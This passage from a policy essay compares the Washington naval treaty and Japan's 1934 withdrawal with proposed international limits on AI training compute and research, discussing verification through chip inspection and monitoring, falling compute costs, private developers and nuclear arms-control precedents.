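The proposal by Scher and colleagues would avoid one source of this grievance by setting the same ceiling on every training run in every country. In form, this is closer to Japan's common upper limit than to the 5:5:3 ratio. The United States might then object to an equal ceiling, much as it objected to equal fleets in 1934. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. Other countries might also resent the council, on which only the United States and China would sit at first.

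Some forbidden AI work would be easier to detect than the rest. Governments can look for large data centres by their power consumption, and they can follow chips through a supply chain that depends on a few companies. New training methods would be harder to detect, like the drawings for Yamato, which foreign intelligence did not discover. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to ban, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Finke expects developers to use the last years of an agreement to prepare for its end if they think nobody will renew it. Japan did this from 1934, when it began work on guns that it could not lawfully mount on a battleship before 1937. An agreement could restrict such preparations, but it would then be harder to enforce.

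Finke also warns that interested parties can organise around a known end date. Japan's navy did this with the slogan about a "crisis of 1935–36".

### Where the comparison fails

A forecaster who understood the retirements of 1933 would have had up to 21 months' warning of Japan's notice, and the ships that followed took years more to build. AI changes much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed ceiling on computing would allow nine times as much effective computing after two years, 243 times after five, and about 14 million times after fifteen, roughly the length of the Washington treaty. The trend is unlikely to hold for fifteen years, but even a few years of it would make a fixed ceiling obsolete.

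Japanese designers also got more out of a fixed tonnage allowance. But the weight of guns and steel limited how far they could go, as the capsizing of the Tomozuru showed, and no similar physical limit has yet stopped AI training methods from improving. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing. They also want governments to be able to change the thresholds while the agreement is in force. The Washington treaty allowed amendments by mutual consent, but the powers never agreed to change the ratio.

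Countries could count each other's warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could often watch. Warships were easier to count than chips are, though counting them did not reveal Yamato's true size or guns. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, since a leading model needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. It is harder to know what the chips are doing, because a building full of them looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues would therefore first send inspectors to the chips and later build monitoring devices into them. Fast progress makes monitoring harder, because each year fewer chips would be enough to break the rules.

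Companies develop most leading AI, and they choose what to train and pay for it themselves. Private yards built warships in the 1930s, but only when navies ordered them and legislatures funded them. Japan could learn a good deal about the future American fleet from a budget vote in Congress. A company may start a training run without even its own government knowing. An agreement could therefore lose its defenders inside a company, and few outsiders would notice. Finke also expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for lifting the limits, whether or not doing so makes AI safer.

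The two cases also differ in how many competitors could catch up. The Washington treaty covered the five strongest naval powers, and no other country could have overtaken them quickly. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the ban on others, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A future agreement could therefore fail because of a country that never signed it, and the kind of warning signs seen in Tokyo would not help predict that.

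### The case for other models

Both proposals rely more on nuclear arms control than on the naval treaties. Finke calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. It had detailed technical requirements and an elaborate system for checking compliance, while the 1922 treaty depended on trust and on what attachés could see. He includes the naval treaty because it also set numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet built. Scher and colleagues point to governments' experience in restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research.

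Hedley Bull's objection to the naval treaties, that limits on some weapons encourage work on others, could also apply to a ceiling on training. Since 2024, developers have improved results partly by letting models compute for longer when answering questions, which a limit on training does not cover. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of computing for training, and that it would work less well the longer governments waited.

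Better verification has not solved the problem of exit, however. New START, the successor to the 1991 treaty, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The extension took effect only two days before the treaty was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the terms, and the treaty has since expired. Inspectors who can find a hidden missile still cannot make a government want to renew an agreement. Japan's decision in 1934 remains useful for studying that problem, though it is only one case.

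A more basic objection to the comparison is that the navies were competing for relative strength. A larger Japanese fleet made the United States less safe and, in the view of Japan's admirals, made Japan safer. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including whoever built it. If the American and Chinese governments agreed, neither would gain by leaving an agreement to race ahead, and the Japanese case would be a poor guide to what they would do. In November 2026 they did not appear to agree. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.
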